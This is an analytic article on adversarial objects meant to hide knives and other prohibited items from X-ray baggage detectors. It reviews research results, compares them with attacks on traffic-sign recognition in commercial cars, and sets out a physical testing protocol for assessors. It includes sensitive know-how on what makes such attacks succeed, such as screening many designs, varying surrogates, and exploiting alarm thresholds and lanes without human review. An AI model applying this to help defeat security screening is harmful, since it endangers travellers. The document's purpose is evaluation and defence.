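The attack did less damage on HiXray. DOAM fell from 63.43 to 54.23 with the control and to 38.96 under attack, so clutter accounts for more than a third of the drop. Scores for laptops hardly changed, which Liu and colleagues attributed to how much of the image a laptop fills. Non-metallic lighters scored almost zero before the attack, so their score could barely fall, which makes the average damage look smaller.

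The experiment favours the attacker because the software computed its objects for the same images on which the researchers then measured the damage, whereas a traveller does not have an X-ray image of the packed bag. Liu and colleagues partly addressed this by preparing objects on HiXray and using them on OPIXray against another copy of DOAM. mAP still fell to 29.40, so the effect did not depend on knowing the exact bags.

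The transfer attacks were also easier than they would be in practice. Objects prepared on the other three detectors lowered DOAM's score to between 38.59 and 55.12, compared with 67.79 for the control. But all four detectors used the same type of network, VGG-16, to extract image features, and all were trained on the same dataset. A company's detector may differ from the attacker's surrogate in both respects.

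Newer detectors score higher than those in the 2023 study. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (Cani, Diou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten newer detector combinations on six public datasets, without attacks. The best scored 92.8 on OPIXray, compared with about 74 for the best in the 2023 study. Adding the DOAM or LIM components to a modern general-purpose detector lowered its average score from about 80 to between 73 and 74. The 2023 figures are good evidence that detectors of that generation had a weakness that clutter does not explain, but they are a poor estimate of how often a current detector would fail.

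### Why a scanner may give a different result

An optimised shape is the best one the software found for a particular model of the scanner, the bag and the detector. If any of these changes, the shape will probably no longer be the best, so most differences between the image files and a real scanner should weaken the design's effect. The effect of ordinary clutter need not shrink in the same way, because clutter is not optimised for the model. The gap between adversarial and control objects will therefore probably narrow on a real machine, even if the total number of misses does not fall.

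Image processing is the difference outsiders can do least about. Besides assigning colours, the scanner's software filters the data and adjusts contrast. Liu and colleagues describe this processing as complex, confidential and very different between types of machine. Smoothing would blur the fine detail of an optimised shape and weaken the attack, while sharpening edges might strengthen it. The manufacturer can measure the effect by running the same raw scans with individual steps switched on and off. An independent laboratory can only compare the scanner's finished image with the one its own model predicted.

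Even without secret processing, the model of the scanner is approximate. Multiplying images is exact if brightness is proportional to the fraction of the beam that gets through, but the formula above allows for an offset, q. Suppose a scanner displays brightness as 0.2 plus 0.8 times that fraction. An object that passes a quarter of the beam then has a brightness of 0.4. If two such objects overlap, a sixteenth of the beam gets through and the scanner displays 0.25, but multiplying the two images gives 0.16. The inserted object is therefore too dark and may disturb the detector more than a real one would. Other display rules could make it too bright. The size of the error can be tested by scanning the real object, alone and then over known items, and running the detector on both the real and the predicted images. The difference in the detector's scores matters more than the difference in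 colour, since a small colour error may change the scores more than a large one.

A printed object never matches its computer model perfectly, and departures from an optimised shape will usually weaken the attack. Liu and colleagues did not measure this effect separately. A laboratory could do so by measuring the finished object, running its actual shape through the software and comparing the result with that of the intended shape. Making several copies would show how much they vary.

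Movement probably matters more. Liu and colleagues modelled bags seen from directly above, with every object fixed in place. At a checkpoint the bag tips, slides and turns, and an object's outline changes with the angle. Their random-position test gives a rough idea of the effect, since the attack lost about 15 of its 51 points when positions were random instead of searched. The software could still fit each shape to its random position, so the attack would probably lose more if an object shifted after it was made. Their physical tests also suggested this. To measure the effect, a team can scan one bag several times without touching it, then after turning it, then after repacking it. The untouched repeats show how much the scanner varies on its own.

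A shoe on top of the adversarial object may hide the feature that misled the detector, while a shoe on top of the knife makes a miss more likely even without an attack. Cani and colleagues report that one common detector scored 87.7 on OPIXray when items lay in the clear and 85.2 when other things covered them heavily. On PIDray, a dataset that includes deliberately hidden items, the same detector scored 91.1 on images with a single, unhidden item and 79.7 on the hidden ones. Ordinary concealment therefore lowered scores by 2.5 to 11.4 points, about as much as the control object did in the 2023 experiment. Packing test bags at several set levels of clutter, with control and adversarial objects at each level, would separate the effect of clutter from that of the attack.

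### How much a change of machine matters

Scanners differ in their sensors, geometry, colour schemes and wear. The best public data on how much these differences affect detection come from the endogenous domain shift (EDS) dataset, which is unrelated to the explosives detection equipment also called EDS. It holds 14,219 images of specially packed bags from three scanners, showing ten kinds of everyday objects. Researchers train a detector on images from one scanner and test it on images from another, which gives six pairings.

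*ALDI-ray* (Heidari, Wang and Zuo, 2025) compares an ordinary Faster R-CNN with ALDI++, a method that adapts a detector to a new scanner using unlabelled images from that scanner. Both use VGG-16. The last column below shows Co-DETR, the strongest of the ten detectors that Cani and colleagues tested, without adaptation. All figures are mAP, rounded to whole numbers.

| Trained on → tested on | Faster R-CNN | With adaptation | Co-DETR |
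|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 1 → 2 | 31 | 48 | 56 |
| Scanner 1 → 3 | 42 | 60 | 68 |
| Scanner 2 → 1 | 35 | 53 | 57 |
| Scanner 2 → 3 | 46 | 61 | 70 |
| Scanner 3 → 1 | 46 | 65 | 69 |
| Scanner 3 → 2 | 41 | 53 | 70 |
| Average | 40 | 56 | 65 |

Neither study reports how a detector scores when trained and tested on the same scanner, so their results don't show how much changing machines contributed to these seemingly low scores. If Faster R-CNN scored 60 when trained and tested on scanner 2, the fall to 31 would mean that changing machines lowered its score by 29 points, but if it scored 45, the drop would be 14.

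The gain from adaptation gives a rough estimate of how much a change of scanner lowers detection scores. The gain averages 16 points for ALDI++ and between 11 and 15 for five older methods, which suggests a loss of at least about that size. The estimate could be too high, because ALDI++ also improves the detector's training in general. The score for knives rose from 16.5 to 41.4 with ALDI++ but stayed between 15 and 18 with the older adaptation methods, so much of that rise may have little to do with the scanner. The estimate could also be too low, because no method recovers the whole loss.

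The bags may differ as well as the machines. Under Cani and colleagues' size classes, 73 per cent of the objects from scanner 1 are large in the image, compared with 29 per cent from scanner 2. The difference could come from the machines' magnification or from what people packed. Detectors find large objects more easily, so the remedy depends on which explanation is right.

With those reservations, changing the scanner seems to lower an unattacked research detector's performance more than the control object did in 2023 and much less than the full attack did. The comparison is only a rough guide to scale, because the datasets contain different items. It also concerns a detector moved to an unfamiliar machine, which a manufacturer would normally avoid by training on its own scanner. The problem is harder for the attacker, because a surrogate trained on public images from other machines is a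 worse guide to the target. Measuring how much less effective an adversarial object becomes on another machine is a separate task, which requires the same objects and the same bags on both scanners, with a detector properly trained for each. Liu and colleagues took their colour curve from one scanner model and ran their physical tests on another, so their physical results include a change of machine, but they did not isolate its effect.

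### From one view to several views or a volume

The attacks in the 2023 study worked on a single flat image. Many scanners take two or more views, and if the system alarms when any view shows a prohibited item, the attack has to succeed in all of them. If an attack succeeds on half of the bags in each of two views, and the results are independent, it would succeed in both views for a quarter of the bags. The true figure is probably between a quarter and a half, because the same objects appear in both views and the same network may examine them. An assessor can measure this figure by recording the detector's output for each view as well as for the bag.

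Adversarial objects designed on flat images will probably lose much of their effect in CT. In a flat image, an object can affect the pixels around a knife because both lie near the same lines through the bag, but in a CT volume the two may be far apart. An outline that the software designed for one viewing direction also gives no particular advantage in three dimensions. Objects designed for CT from the start could still work, because a neural network that reads voxels may have exploitable weaknesses too.

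An mAP from CT volumes is not comparable with one from flat images, and neither is a fall in mAP, because good overlap between predicted and true boxes is harder to achieve in three dimensions. An early study, *On the Evaluation of Prohibited Item Classification and Detection* (Wang, Bhowmik and Breckon, 2020), extended two flat-image detectors to volumes from one CT scanner. The best versions reached an mAP of about 76 for bottles and 88 for handguns, from datasets of only 305 and 267 bags, and the study tested no attacks. It counted a box as correct if it overlapped the true one by 10 per cent, against the usual 50 per cent in flat images. A box of the right size, shifted by a fifth of its length along each axis, overlaps the true box by 47 per cent in a flat image but 34 per cent in a volume.

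A fair comparison would send the same packed bags through both types of scanner and count missed bags. Where that is impractical, a laboratory can calculate flat views from a CT volume, then give the flat views to one detector and the volume to the other. This removes differences in packing, though the calculated views will not look exactly like those from a real flat-image scanner.

### The case for simulation, and its limits

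Despite the many differences between software tests and scanners, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *PADetBench* for more simulation, because physical experiments are slow, expensive and nearly impossible to repeat under identical conditions. In published comparisons of camera attacks, the viewing angle and the shadows often differ between the image with the attack and the image without it, and either can mislead a detector by itself.

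One benchmark uses CARLA, a driving simulator, to test 48 detectors against 23 published attacks on the detection of vehicles, people and traffic signs. In the main tests, each attack appears in 7,200 images that combine three objects, ten kinds of weather, five distances, three locations and sixteen camera angles. Each image is paired with a clean image that has the same light and viewpoint but no attack, and a further set with random noise serves as a control. If a detector finds a car in the clean image but misses it in the attacked one, the attack is the only thing that changed. No laboratory could match that with real cars, and a baggage simulator would also mean that nobody has to handle weapons.

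These results are a reason to be cautious about the figures in attack papers. Some attacks on vehicle detection cut detectors' recall by more than 70 per cent, and others by less than 20 per cent. Most attacks on person detection also stayed below 20 per cent, which Lian and colleagues link to the use of flat patches that work only under particular conditions. They also found attacks that performed worse than in the papers that introduced them, and suggest this is because newer detectors are more robust and the benchmark covers a wider range of conditions. Both reasons could apply to the 2023 baggage results, though a camera benchmark cannot confirm this.

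The benchmark's main results compare simulated images with one another, which is enough to rank attacks inside the simulator. Whether the ranking holds outside it depends on how faithful the simulator is, and a second project shows how much that can matter.

*Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested adversarial objects against detectors that use LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The tests used recorded road scans, then simulated ones, and finally a small physical set-up. On the recorded scans, an object optimised against one detector reduced its precision by 15 per cent, while a plain control object reduced it by about 1 per cent. On the simulated scans, both reduced it by 29 per cent, and the control was at least as effective as the optimised objects on three of the five detectors.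 An assessor with only one of these datasets would have attributed the loss to the object's design if the scans were recorded, but to the mere presence of an object if they were simulated.

Changing a single setting could have a similar effect. In one simulated traffic scene, the control object lowered another detector's mAP from 61 to 58 without sensor noise and from 73 to 41 with it. The higher starting score with noise is also odd, because noise should not normally help a detector find an unaltered car.

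Cheng and colleagues conclude that simulation can stand in for physical testing. They base this on one printed object that also worked on a small real car, and they give no measured rates to compare with the simulated ones. The result shows that an object that works in simulation can also work on a real sensor, but not how often this happens. They also set the strength of the returning laser signal to zero throughout, because it varies so much between sensors. In baggage screening, the equivalent would be leaving out the scanner's colour processing, which is one of the most likely reasons for a wrong answer.

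A simulator for baggage therefore needs its own test against real scans. The team would pack a set of bags that it had not used to build or tune the simulator, scan each one with no added object, with a control object and with an adversarial object, and then simulate the same arrangements. The simulator has to reproduce the change in the detector's output, not just produce similar-looking images. Suppose it predicts that the control lowers the probability of detection by 5 percentage points and the adversarial object by 25, while the real scans show drops of 6 and 14. The simulator is then about right on the effect of clutter but exaggerates the effect of the adversarial design. The team could still use it to choose which bags and conditions to scan, if it ranks them correctly, but should not cite the 25-point drop in a security claim. The team would need to repeat the test after any change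 to the scanner's image processing.

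## What happened when research attacks were tried on commercial products

A tester who cannot inspect the manufacturer's detector has to develop attacks using a research model, even with a perfect simulator of the scanner. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether success against such a model predicts success against a baggage screening product. Among other commercial products, the fullest evidence comes from cars that read traffic signs.

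The research on cars applies to bag screening only by analogy. In both fields, companies keep their detectors secret, so outsiders have to rely on transfer attacks. But printed patterns work on a car's camera, which sees a sign many times as the car passes, while a bag normally goes through the scanner once. The success rates for cars therefore can't be used to estimate success rates for bags. The car research is more useful for showing how far laboratory and product results can differ, and why.

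### Three published attacks on four cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether stickers that hide a sign from research models also hide it from new cars. It lists six earlier studies of physical attacks on sign recognition. Only two of them tested a commercial car, and each tested only one car model.

Wang and colleagues chose the three hiding attacks, known as RP₂, SIB and FTE, that had already transferred between research models in physical tests. None of the original teams had released its code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks from the papers, with advice from the original teams. They tested the rebuilt attacks on research models first, because otherwise a failure on a car might only have meant that the copy was poor. In these tests, the attacks succeeded 60.5, 84.5 and 98.7 per cent of the time, compared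 with 63.5, 60.5 and 98.8 per cent in the original papers.

The team prepared each attack on two surrogates, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and for two signs, a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit, which made twelve printed designs. The four cars were 2023 or 2024 models from best-selling brands in the United States. One recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, which gave five pairings of car and sign. With six designs for each pairing, the team tested 30 combinations. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park in steady sunlight. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

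Earlier studies had mostly measured success at model level, as the share of camera frames in which the detector missed the sign. Wang and colleagues measured it at system level, counting an attack as successful only if the car failed to show the driver the sign when the driver needed it. By that measure, 28 of the 30 combinations had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent for transfer attacks in the original papers.

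| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The fall comes partly from the stricter measure and partly from the mix of tests. Attacks succeeded in none of the 18 speed-limit combinations and in 2 of the 12 stop-sign combinations (17 per cent). The overall figure might have been higher if the tests had included more cars that read stop signs.

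Three runs per combination is also a small sample. An attack that works half the time will fail all three runs in one case out of eight, so no successes for a single combination is weak evidence. The 28 unsuccessful combinations together are much stronger evidence, because they total 84 runs, and a true success rate of even 10 per cent would have produced about eight successes.

### The gap runs both ways

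RP₂ had the lowest laboratory transfer success of the three, at under 20 per cent, yet one version of it hid the stop sign from one of the four cars in all three runs. One version of SIB did the same to the same car. FTE, with a reported 89.8 per cent, failed on all four cars, although it had worked on an unidentified commercial car in its original study.

An assessor who had tried only the attack with the best published record would therefore have missed the weakness in the one car that had one. Success also depended on the surrogate, since RP₂ worked only when the team prepared it on Faster R-CNN, and SIB only when they prepared it on YOLO v5. Two of the six stop-sign designs exposed the weakness. This is a good reason to test a scanner with several attacks from several surrogates, including some attacks that did badly in research papers.

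Wang and colleagues could not establish why a popular car was easier to fool than the research models. They suggest that its maker may have tuned the system to avoid false detections, or that a long development cycle may have left it with an older type of model. Both explanations could apply to scanners. If a manufacturer sets a high alarm threshold to keep lanes moving, an attack doesn't have to lower a threat's score as far to cause a miss. A certified configuration may also stay in service while research models improve. An attack that works poorly on research models in the laboratory could therefore still work on a product.

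The result also depends on how the attacker selects designs. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, reported that around 40 per cent of their printed signs fooled the recognition system of a production car. They had started with about 1,500 candidate designs, used a second research model to cut these to about 100, and then chose a smaller set by hand. The success rate would have been much lower for designs picked at random. An attacker who can screen designs privately needs only one that works, so a test of a few unselected designs may understate the danger.

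But their scoring would be wrong for baggage screening. They wanted the car to misread the speed limit, so they counted a sign that the car ignored as a failed attack and a freeze of about a minute as a success. At a checkpoint, an attacker wants the system to ignore the prohibited item, and a freeze would be an availability failure.

### How memory turns many near-misses into a detection

To explain the low success rate, Wang and colleagues looked at how the cars handled a sign after detecting it. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed the sign, waited for up to a minute, and then drove the car past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still acted on the sign, because they had stored its type and position until they passed the spot.

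A car with this kind of memory needs to detect the sign only once, so a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when a detection could enter the memory. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the attack's chances of success at each of m such moments, and the moments are independent, then:

chance of hiding the sign throughout = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

If an attack has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each of ten moments, its chance of succeeding at all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. A model-level test would give a success rate of 90 per cent for the same attack.

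The formula also exposes attacks that fail at one distance. Against the research model it was designed to attack, RP₂ hid the sign in nearly every frame at 20 to 30 metres but in only 10 per cent of frames at 5 to 10 metres. Its average over all distances was 56.8 per cent, but Wang and colleagues' formula, applied with a range of normal driving speeds and memory times, gave an estimate of 6.6 per cent.

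Memory has the opposite effect on an attack that creates a false sign, because one success is enough. The chance of success is 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₘ). With ten independent moments and only a 10 per cent chance at each, a false sign appears 65 per cent of the time. Ma, Wang and colleagues later tested such an attack on two commercial cars and reported 97 per cent success (*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, 2025). They cleared the cars' memory between runs, so one run could not help the next. In their outdoor tests on research models, the average was 83.3 per cent. The cars were easier to fool than the models in these tests, but the researchers tested the cars only on a sunny afternoon, and the model average includes tests at night.

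Other parts of a vehicle can also compensate for a detector's errors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused more than 70 per cent misdetection could still fail to affect the car's driving when the test included tracking, planning and control.

Memory cannot fully explain the results on the four cars, because the car without it resisted all six attacks and both successful attacks were against a car that had it. The scoring may be part of the reason. A stop-sign attack counted as a failure if the car displayed the sign before passing it, so one brief detection could have been enough even without memory. The low speed also gave the cars more chances to detect the sign, since covering the 50 metres from the starting point takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If the memory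 explanation is right, the same attacks might succeed more often in normal traffic.

### Are the moments independent?

The 35 per cent figure depends on the attack's failures being independent of one another. That is doubtful, because the same printed design, sunlight and network are present throughout the approach.

Suppose the lighting lets the attack work at all ten moments in nine runs out of ten, and the attack never works in the remaining run. The success rate at each moment is still 90 per cent, but the sign now stays hidden in 90 per cent of runs. If every run instead contains exactly one failure, at a random moment, the rate at each moment is again 90 per cent, but the car detects the sign in every run. The same model-level result is therefore compatible with any system-level result from 0 to 90 per cent.

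The number of moments is uncertain too. Wang and colleagues did not know how long a car had to detect a sign before storing it in memory, so they averaged over times from 0.05 seconds to 1 second. If an attack has a 90 per cent chance of success at each moment and must succeed at every one, its overall chance is 59 per cent over five independent moments and almost zero over a hundred. But two frames taken a twentieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so treating them as independent makes the attack look weaker than it is.

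The road tests also suggest that the outcomes had shared causes. All three runs agreed in every one of the 30 combinations. The two successes are stronger evidence of this than the 28 failures, because a very weak attack would also fail three times. If each run had an independent 35 per cent chance of success, all three would succeed only 4 per cent of the time. Either these attacks worked almost perfectly at every moment, or they tended to succeed or fail at all moments together. Morgulis and colleagues likewise found that a sign which fooled their car did so on almost every lap, which suggests that the outcome depended mainly on the design rather than on chance during each pass.

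Wang and colleagues could see only what the cars displayed, so they could not check the assumption directly. A scanner manufacturer can check it by logging the detector's output at each stage, measuring how often the attack succeeds at all stages for the same bag, and comparing that rate with the product of the separate rates. If the product is 35 per cent and the measured rate is 70 per cent, the stages tend to fail together and the formula overstates the system's safety.

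### Second chances at a checkpoint

Taking several X-ray views of a bag is the closest equivalent to the car's camera capturing a sign repeatedly. If an alarm in any view is enough to flag the bag, an attack with a 90 per cent chance of success in each of three views succeeds for 73 per cent of bags when the views are independent, and for up to 90 per cent when they are not. Three views offer much less protection than ten moments. This rule also raises the false alarm rate, from 5 per cent in each of three independent views to 14 per cent for the bag.

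Some detectors combine the views before deciding. *Dual-view X-ray Detection* (2024) reports that adding a second view to a research detector of this kind raised its detection accuracy for umbrellas from 33.9 to 58.6 per cent. That gain was measured on ordinary images, however, and an attacker faces one combined decision instead of two separate ones. An attacker also faces only one decision with a CT detector that judges the whole volume at once. An assessor should ask the developer at what stage the software combines its evidence.

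Explosives alarms are a weaker safeguard against a missed knife, because they help only if something else in the bag sets them off. In the experiment by Huegli and colleagues, the simulated explosives system gave false alarms on 7 per cent of images. If the rate were the same for bags containing knives, a screener using alarm-only viewing would see about 7 of every 100 bags in which the APID software had missed a knife.

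Even among those seven, screeners would miss some of the knives, because the misplaced alarm that brings the bag to a screener can also draw attention away from the knife. The Swiss research organisation CASRA, which took part in the study, recommends in its newsletter that screeners inspect the whole image after every explosives alarm (CASRA's *Science & Security*, 2025). It also recommends CT equipment for its lower false alarm rate, but fewer false alarms would send even fewer of these bags to a screener.

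Alarm-only viewing removes human review, the most valuable second chance to catch a threat, for every bag without an alarm. In hold baggage screening, according to ICAO, explosives detection already clears some bags without a screener seeing the image. Canada may be next to use the practice for cabin bags. CATSA, the country's screening authority, reports in *Beyond the Checkpoint* that it has run preliminary tests at its own facility and plans an airport trial.

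A scanner that makes one decision per bag, in a lane where nobody looks at cleared bags, has few of the safeguards that may have protected the cars. The low success rate of attacks on cars is therefore a poor reason to trust such a lane.

### What was commercial in the X-ray study

Wang and colleagues tested complete products, including each manufacturer's secret detector. In the 2023 X-ray study, Liu and colleagues used a commercial scanner with research detectors. Their ethics statement says that existing detection models, "even commercial systems", can easily be deceived, which goes beyond what they tested. They describe one of their detectors, a Faster R-CNN, as "similar" to the manufacturer's, but they had no access to the manufacturer's software and offer no evidence of how close the two were.

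The experiment does support the narrower claim that the objects still misled research detectors after a commercial scanner had captured and processed the images. The car results give reason not to guess whether the scanner manufacturer's own detector would have done better or worse.

Liu and colleagues told two security inspection companies and an airport checkpoint about their results. They say they helped begin strengthening the companies' detectors by training them on attack examples, but they give no test results for those products.

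As of December 2026, there appears to be no later published test of an attack on a vendor's baggage detector. *CRaFT-XDet* (2026), a November paper on a new research detector for X-ray images, still cites the 2023 study. The closest recent work, *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (2026), concerns the screening of people. It evaluates ten imaging algorithms with measured signals and a white-box attacker, but again not a vendor's complete scanner.

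Official evaluations examine complete products, but ECAC's public list gives only the approved configurations, not results under attack. Companies and authorities may have run attack tests in private. An assessor who receives such results should check that the tests used the manufacturer's own detector, in the software version now on sale, and not just a commercial scanner.

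## Running a physical test on a scanner

There appears to be no public protocol for testing a baggage detector with adversarial objects, so a laboratory has to adapt one from explosives testing. The most detailed model is a protocol that a task force drew up for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Research Council published in 1993. It covers machines that alarm without human help, and it allows for deliberate attempts to defeat them (countermeasures). TSA's *Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2019) adds rules for handling test items, suppliers and data. Both documents concentrate on how often a machine detects a threat. In an attack test, the laboratory also has to find out why the machine missed one, which requires more comparisons between scans.

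### Permission and custody

The laboratory needs permission from the security authority and the scanner's owner before it handles any prohibited item. At an airport, the police also need to know about the test. TSA test directors brief law enforcement officers on how often the team will send threat items through a checkpoint and how it will end each trial. Without that briefing, a detection could set off a real emergency response.

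Tracking custody of test objects protects both the public and the results. Under the National Research Council protocol, the test team directly supervises the placing, moving and removal of threats, keeps a chain-of-custody record and puts barcodes on bags, threats and countermeasure items. In an attack test, an adversarial object and its control may look alike, and if the person packing the bag swaps them, the laboratory will attribute a miss to the wrong object. Signs of weak custody are a gap in an object's log between two scans, or an image that shows a different object from the one logged.

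The findings also need protection. The TSA treats each day's results from tests with threat items as sensitive, and treats the compiled results as secret because they reveal where the system is vulnerable.

### Inert items and simulants

The team can use a real knife in the test. A deactivated or replica gun can replace a working one, but the team should check that its scan still contains the features the detector relies on. Testing for explosives usually requires a simulant, an inert material with the same relevant properties as the explosive.

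Michael, Alansari and colleagues (2026) describe a large recent collection of this kind, Falcon-X, in *Falcon*. They packed bags with inert samples of the parts of a dismantled bomb and made 7,000 scans on a dual-energy scanner. In place of explosives they used powders that matched the density and effective atomic number (a single figure for how a mixture absorbs X-rays) of the real materials. They planned variations in how the parts lay in the bag and how much the other contents covered them, from fully visible to heavily concealed, which prevents a result from depending on one convenient arrangement. The full dataset has about 50,000 images, but only the 7,000 original scans are evidence of what a scanner records, because software produced the rest by erasing parts from them.

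Their account of the collection describes no comparison between the powders and real explosives on the same scanner. Vahčič, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Development of Inert, Polymer-Bonded Simulants for Explosives Detection Systems*, explain that such a comparison is necessary because manufacturers calculate density and effective atomic number in different, secret ways, so a material that matches an explosive on one machine may not match it on another. The team, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, collected data from more than 900 scans of over 40 real explosives. They then tested six solid simulants on nine commercial scanner models, and the scanners alarmed in almost every case. They also found that objects of the same composition but different shape could give different readings, so a laboratory that reshapes a simulant needs to check it again.

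Some testers have chosen simulants simply because they were "convenient" and happened to make a detector alarm, according to Lawrence and Van Houten (2025) in *Simulants for Chemical and Explosive Threats*. At the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, where they work, developers first compare the properties of the simulant and the explosive on paper or by measurement. They then scan the two side by side on the system under test, with its current firmware and algorithms and in all relevant orientations. Finally, they decide whether the simulant suits its intended use, including the local temperature and humidity and how it must be placed among clothes and electronics. *New Guide for Development, Verification, Validation, and Documentation*, a draft from the standards organisation ASTM, is meant to make such methods consistent. A presentation from LLNL recommends telling users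 about any known differences between a simulant and the explosive.

For an attack test, the laboratory has to compare the confidence scores of the simulant and the real material, not just check that both cause an alarm. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.5, the real material scores 0.6 and the simulant scores 0.9. An attack that lowers each score by 0.2 would hide the real material, at 0.4, but the simulant would still cause an alarm, at 0.7. The laboratory would wrongly report that the detector had resisted the attack. The comparison also has to use the algorithm under attack, because a simulant that works for an explosives algorithm may not work for APID software, which relies on other features.

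### A frozen configuration

Before testing starts, the TSA team lists the machine's critical hardware, firmware, software, databases, manuals and settings. It notes any difference between the machine and its documentation, and the test can be suspended if a difference is unapproved. An ECAC list entry gives the hardware, algorithm version, trays and operating procedure, which are a good start for such a record. For an attack test, the record should also include the alarm threshold and the version of the image-processing software, since a change in either could turn a detection into a miss.

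The National Research Council protocol lets the manufacturer use the test bags beforehand to calibrate the machine and set its threshold. After that, the manufacturer may not change any settings until the test on that group of bags is over. The manufacturer does not learn how often threats will appear or where they will be. It makes sense to withhold the adversarial objects too, because a manufacturer that had already scanned them could tune the detector to their shapes. The team also disconnects the machine from outside networks. Technicians could make changes during maintenance, so TSA staff watch them and record any attempt to read system logs or alter files.

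These precautions keep the team from mistaking the effect of a software change for the effect of an attack. If a technician installs an update on Wednesday, and the team scans most of the control objects before the update and most of the adversarial objects after it, the difference between the two sets of results will include the effect of the update.

Control bags, which the team packs once and leaves alone, can expose such a change. They differ from control objects, which go into the test bags. In the National Research Council's model schedule, the team scans two control bags, one with a threat and one without, ten times each before the main runs. It repeats this at various times during the test and at the end of each day. If the readings have shifted and nobody can explain why, the team may have to start again.

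### Representative bags

A detector that works well on half-empty bags may do worse on a family's holiday luggage, where an attack may also work differently. Under the National Research Council protocol, the team therefore measures real passengers' bags on the features that affect the machine's performance, divides each feature's range into bands, and picks test bags in proportion to how often each combination of bands occurs. If there are 20 combinations, each covering 5 per cent of passengers' bags, one bag from each makes a representative set of 20.

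The protocol also suggests that the FAA build a standard set of about 1,000 lost bags, varied by material, weight and season. One of the machines it was written for measured nitrogen, which is of little use to a detector that looks for the shape of a blade. For APID software, the number of electronic devices, the density of the packing and the overlap between items probably matter more. Testers can often spot an unrepresentative set before any attack, because the detector does much better on it than on other bags.

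### Paired layouts and control objects

The protocol recommends scanning the same bag with and without a threat, at least six times each. An attack test needs more versions of each bag, because the team has to vary the added object as well as the prohibited item.

| | No added object | Control object | Adversarial object |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited item in the bag** | Normal detection | Detection with extra clutter | Detection under attack |
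| **No prohibited item** | Normal false alarms | False alarms from extra clutter | Alarms caused by the adversarial object |

The bottom row matters because its last cell can change the conclusion. An adversarial object that sets off alarms by itself would be a poor choice for a smuggler, even if it hid the knife perfectly. In a bag with a knife, the same alarm would count as a detection, and the team might think the detector had found the knife.

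Pairing prevents differences between bags from being mistaken for differences between objects, but only if nothing else in the bag moves. Vahčič and colleagues held their simulants in place with fitted foam inserts. Leaving the same insert in a test bag throughout makes the other contents less likely to slide into the gap when the object is removed. A team can check for movement by comparing the two images of a pair, which should differ only where the object was.

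In their vase experiment, Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero filmed the vase in two positions with each patch, but in only one position without a patch, and used that baseline for both. Based on their frame counts, the plain white paper scores 0.29 with the vase in the centre and 0.20 with it slightly to one side. The paper may have hidden the vase less well at the side, or the detector may have found the vase easier to recognise there even without the paper. A separate baseline for each position would have distinguished between these explanations.

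The control object should be similar in size to the adversarial one, weaken the beam about as much, and go in exactly the same place. Without a control, a report can give only one figure for the drop in the detector's performance, and readers tend to attribute all of it to the attack.

### Random order and recorded positions

If the team scans all the bags without an added object on Monday and all the attacked ones on Friday, the results will reflect anything else that changed during the week. Packers who expect an attack to work may also bias the results by unintentionally putting the object where it seems most likely to succeed.

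The National Research Council's model schedule uses 120 bags in six groups of 20. The team mixes bags from two groups in random order and assigns 20 threats at random to the bags of one group. It runs the mixed bags through the scanner nine times, flipping or turning them between runs so that the threats sit in different places. Then it moves the threats to the other group and repeats the runs. Once all six groups have been used, the team has made 1,080 scans with a threat and 1,080 without. Every bag has been scanned both with and without a threat, so nobody can learn to spot threats by recognizing the bag.

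An attack test can adapt this schedule. Scanning each of 120 bags in all six versions in the table, with each version in three positions, again gives 2,160 scans. At an assumed three minutes per scan, including repacking, that takes 108 hours, or about three working weeks. This is within the two weeks to two months that the TSA gives as the usual length of a formal laboratory test.

Random positions show how an object performs when nobody has chosen a good place for it, but they may miss the worst case. The National Research Council advises the FAA to consider further tests in the least favourable places if the machine's response depends on where the threat lies. An attack test therefore also needs a set of scans with chosen positions, which the team should report separately. In both sets, the team has to measure or photograph the object's position so that others can repeat the scan.

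### More than one machine

If a claim covers a scanner configuration, the laboratory should test at least two units of it, because sensors age and calibrations differ. Other scanner models need their own tests and claims. The results don't show how many units were tested, so a reader has to compare the number of serial numbers in the log with the scope of the claim.

The National Research Council's *Configuration Management and Performance Verification of Explosives-Detection Systems* (1998) proposed a portable set of bags for comparing machines. The set would contain simulants and might have 430 bags, a fifth of the number in the certification set. The FAA would scan it at its own laboratory during certification and again on machines at airports. It could then check whether the laboratory and airport machines classified the same bags correctly, as well as whether their overall rates agreed.

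Bag-by-bag agreement is especially useful after an attack. Suppose two units each miss 10 of 100 attacked bags. If they miss the same 10, the attack has probably found a weakness they share. If they miss 10 different bags, small variations between the machines or the scans probably determine which bags are missed, and an attacker could not predict which ones would get through.

### Staff who do not know which bags are attacked

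People involved in a test may act differently if they know it is under way, even though the software cannot detect the test. Someone who knows that a bag holds an adversarial object may place the bag more carefully in the tray, search it more thoroughly or label its image more generously.

In the National Research Council protocol, a separate "Red Team" can pack the threat bags so that the test team can identify them but the machine's operators cannot. The TSA also conceals its checkpoint tests, because screeners who know about a test may change how they work. It hides the schedule, the storage place and the identity of the person carrying the test item, and it varies the times and frequency of the tests from day to day. If screeners miss the item, nobody tells them there was a test.

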